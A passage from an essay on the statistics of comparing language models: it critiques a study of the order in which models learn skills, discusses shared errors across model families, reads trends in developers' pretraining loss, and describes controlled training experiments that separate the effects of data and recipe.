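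For each pair of models, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

The study describes nine models and 45 pairs, but nine models make only 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs, and 45 pairs require ten models. The results table includes a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, that the description omits. The appendix uses 36 pairs, with as many as 107 tasks in some comparisons. The discrepancy makes little difference to the main result, since leaving out the extra model changes the average only from 0.81 to 0.82.

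A bigger concern is that the 45 pairs aren't independent. Each model appears in nine of them, so one unusual model would affect nine results. The ten models come from four families, two of which (OLMo 2 and OLMo 3) share a developer. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is therefore closer to three or four cases than to 45. We can't get a better number by putting 0.81 into the formula for effective sample size, because that formula uses the correlation in one trait across families, whereas 0.81 describes how similarly two models rank many tasks.

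Some of the tasks are also related. Six of the compound tasks begin by translating an English word into French, so a model that can't translate will fail all six. Liu and colleagues also gave every task that a model never learned the same last place, so two models' orders can match partly because both models failed the same tasks. The P-values, all below one in ten million, are too small because their calculation assumes the tasks are independent. They also test only whether the orders are completely unrelated, which few people would expect when some tasks are so much harder than others.

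Family resemblance doesn't explain the agreement, because the published correlations average 0.82 for pairs within a family and 0.81 for pairs from different families. Size seems to matter more. OLMo 2 1B agrees more closely with Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72). The two LLM360 models have a correlation of 0.87, although one was trained mostly on ordinary text and the other with a focus on code. These comparisons are the study's best evidence that the order isn't specific to one developer's recipe.

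The agreement depends heavily on what counts as learning a skill. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 80% of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They reply that a weak model can pass such a threshold without being competent. A model whose accuracy on a task peaks at 10%, for example, would count as having learned it at 8%. That is a fair objection, but fixed thresholds mix up when a model learns a task with how well it eventually does. Two models that find the same tasks hard will reach 80% on those tasks late or never, even if the timing of their improvement has little in common.

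Family resemblance also reappears when the threshold is relative. With the threshold set at half of each model's best score, the average correlation is 0.64 within families and 0.50 between them. Most of the difference comes from the three Pythia models, which were trained on the same text in the same order. The safest interpretation is that similar tasks are hard for models from different families, and that the timing of learning depends more on the training recipe and data.

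Relatives also affect a second result. Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on a compound task would change over training from tasks that the model represents similarly internally. On average, the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the comparison set included other compound tasks, so the prediction for French-to-English translation in capitals could draw on the same translation in lower case. When only simple tasks remained, the average error rose from about 0.11 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shape of the accuracy curves was still fairly predictable, but their height was much less so.

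### Inheritance, borrowing and convergence

Galton's problem concerns why two languages might share a feature. They may have inherited it from a common ancestor, one may have borrowed it from the other, or each may have developed it separately. Models can share features for similar reasons, and each reason calls for a different check.

| Reason | Languages | Models | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
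| Inheritance | Spanish *agua* and Italian *acqua*, both from Latin | Two fine-tuned copies of one model | Compare the weights |
| Borrowing | English *café*, from French | A model trained on another's answers | Retrain without those answers |
| Convergence | Words like *mama* in unrelated languages | Separate models that learn the same pattern from similar text | Change one model's text |

Inheritance in this strict sense probably doesn't explain the skill order, because the different sizes and families began from separate random weights. Borrowing is harder to rule out for recent models, since the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. Drawing on a common source of human-written text is more like sharing an environment, and Felsenstein warned that two traits can be correlated because both respond to the same environment.

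Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a connection between two models than shared right ones, because both models can be right by knowing the answer. Scholars likewise use shared mistakes to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from others. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match 33% of the time.

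Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also reported that year that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They saw this as a problem for using one model to check another.

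Shared mistakes don't prove borrowing, because models trained on the same text can make some of the same mistakes independently. Some of an accurate model's remaining "errors" may also be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong, and a second accurate model would give the same answers. Still, the results are evidence against treating model families as unrelated when calculating an effective sample size. They also suggest that this assumption is becoming less accurate, since the correlation between families seems to grow as models improve.

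### Successive versions from one developer

A developer's successive releases are also easy to mistake for the trajectory of a single run. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and later models have gone below 0.8.

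*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Over nine months, loss would fall by about 0.017 at the old rate and about 0.117 at the new one.

In a single run, each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. But OpenAI's models changed in size and design over these years, so most of them probably began from new random weights and are better treated as separate runs with a shared recipe. Developers reuse the code, data and methods that worked, so an improvement made once lowers the loss of every later version.

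This makes it hard to say how many separate events lie behind the faster fall. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. A model released around March 2026 would then have received two years of accumulated research almost at once, and quick increases in scale would have followed. Every later model would have inherited the gain. If so, the models since February are several measurements of one recovery, and the steep line may not continue. gw presents this as the default hypothesis rather than as established fact, which seems right. More releases from OpenAI could show whether the fast rate lasts, but not whether it is typical of the industry.

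To establish a general trend, we need models from other developers. In December, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with a second series, Anthropic's own loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That curve also falls over time, and it adds more to the case for a general trend than a fourteenth OpenAI model would. Two developers are still a very small sample, and they aren't fully independent, because researchers change jobs and read one another's papers.

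However, a clear exception from one developer can be enough to refute a general claim. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites OpenAI's record against the view that pretraining has stopped producing better models. Estimating how fast the whole field is moving requires evidence from several developers.

Separating developers can also change what a trend seems to mean. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist split the scores by developer and found that OpenAI's models sped up then, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, so the two speed-ups don't add up to a fourfold speed-up of the whole field. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning,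 which Anthropic adopted later. The data are sparse, but the example is a good argument for comparing each developer's models with its own earlier ones.

### Experiments that the comparative method can't run

Biologists can rerun evolution with bacteria or digital organisms, but not with large animals such as whales. For most questions about these animals, they have to compare the species that evolved and use the comparative method to try to correct for shared ancestry afterwards. Researchers who study models can often avoid this problem by choosing in advance which models to train.

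Models from 2025 had both better training text and better recipes than models from 2019. Because the two improved together, comparing released models can't easily separate their effects. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated them by training small models with combinations that never occurred historically, such as an old recipe with new text. They represented each year from 2019 to 2025 with one published recipe and one collection of text, and repeated runs with different seeds.

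In the largest training runs, which used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, newer text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. No statistical correction to a list of released models could have separated the two effects so directly. These runs were tiny by current standards, though, and the relative size of the effects may differ in large models. The repeated seeds also measure only random variation between runs. Each year still has one recipe and one collection of text, so if the text chosen for 2023 was unusually good, running more seeds would not show this.

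A similar experiment could test why models from different families learn skills in the same order. Researchers could train many small models from separate random weights, assign each one an amount of French text at random while keeping the total amount of text the same, and record when each model learned plurals and translation. If the models given more French learned translation before plurals, the usual order would depend at least partly on what is common on the web. If models still learned translation after plurals even when French was abundant, the difficulty of the task would be a better explanation. Researchers would also have to vary the architecture and the rest of the text to find out whether the result held for other training setups.
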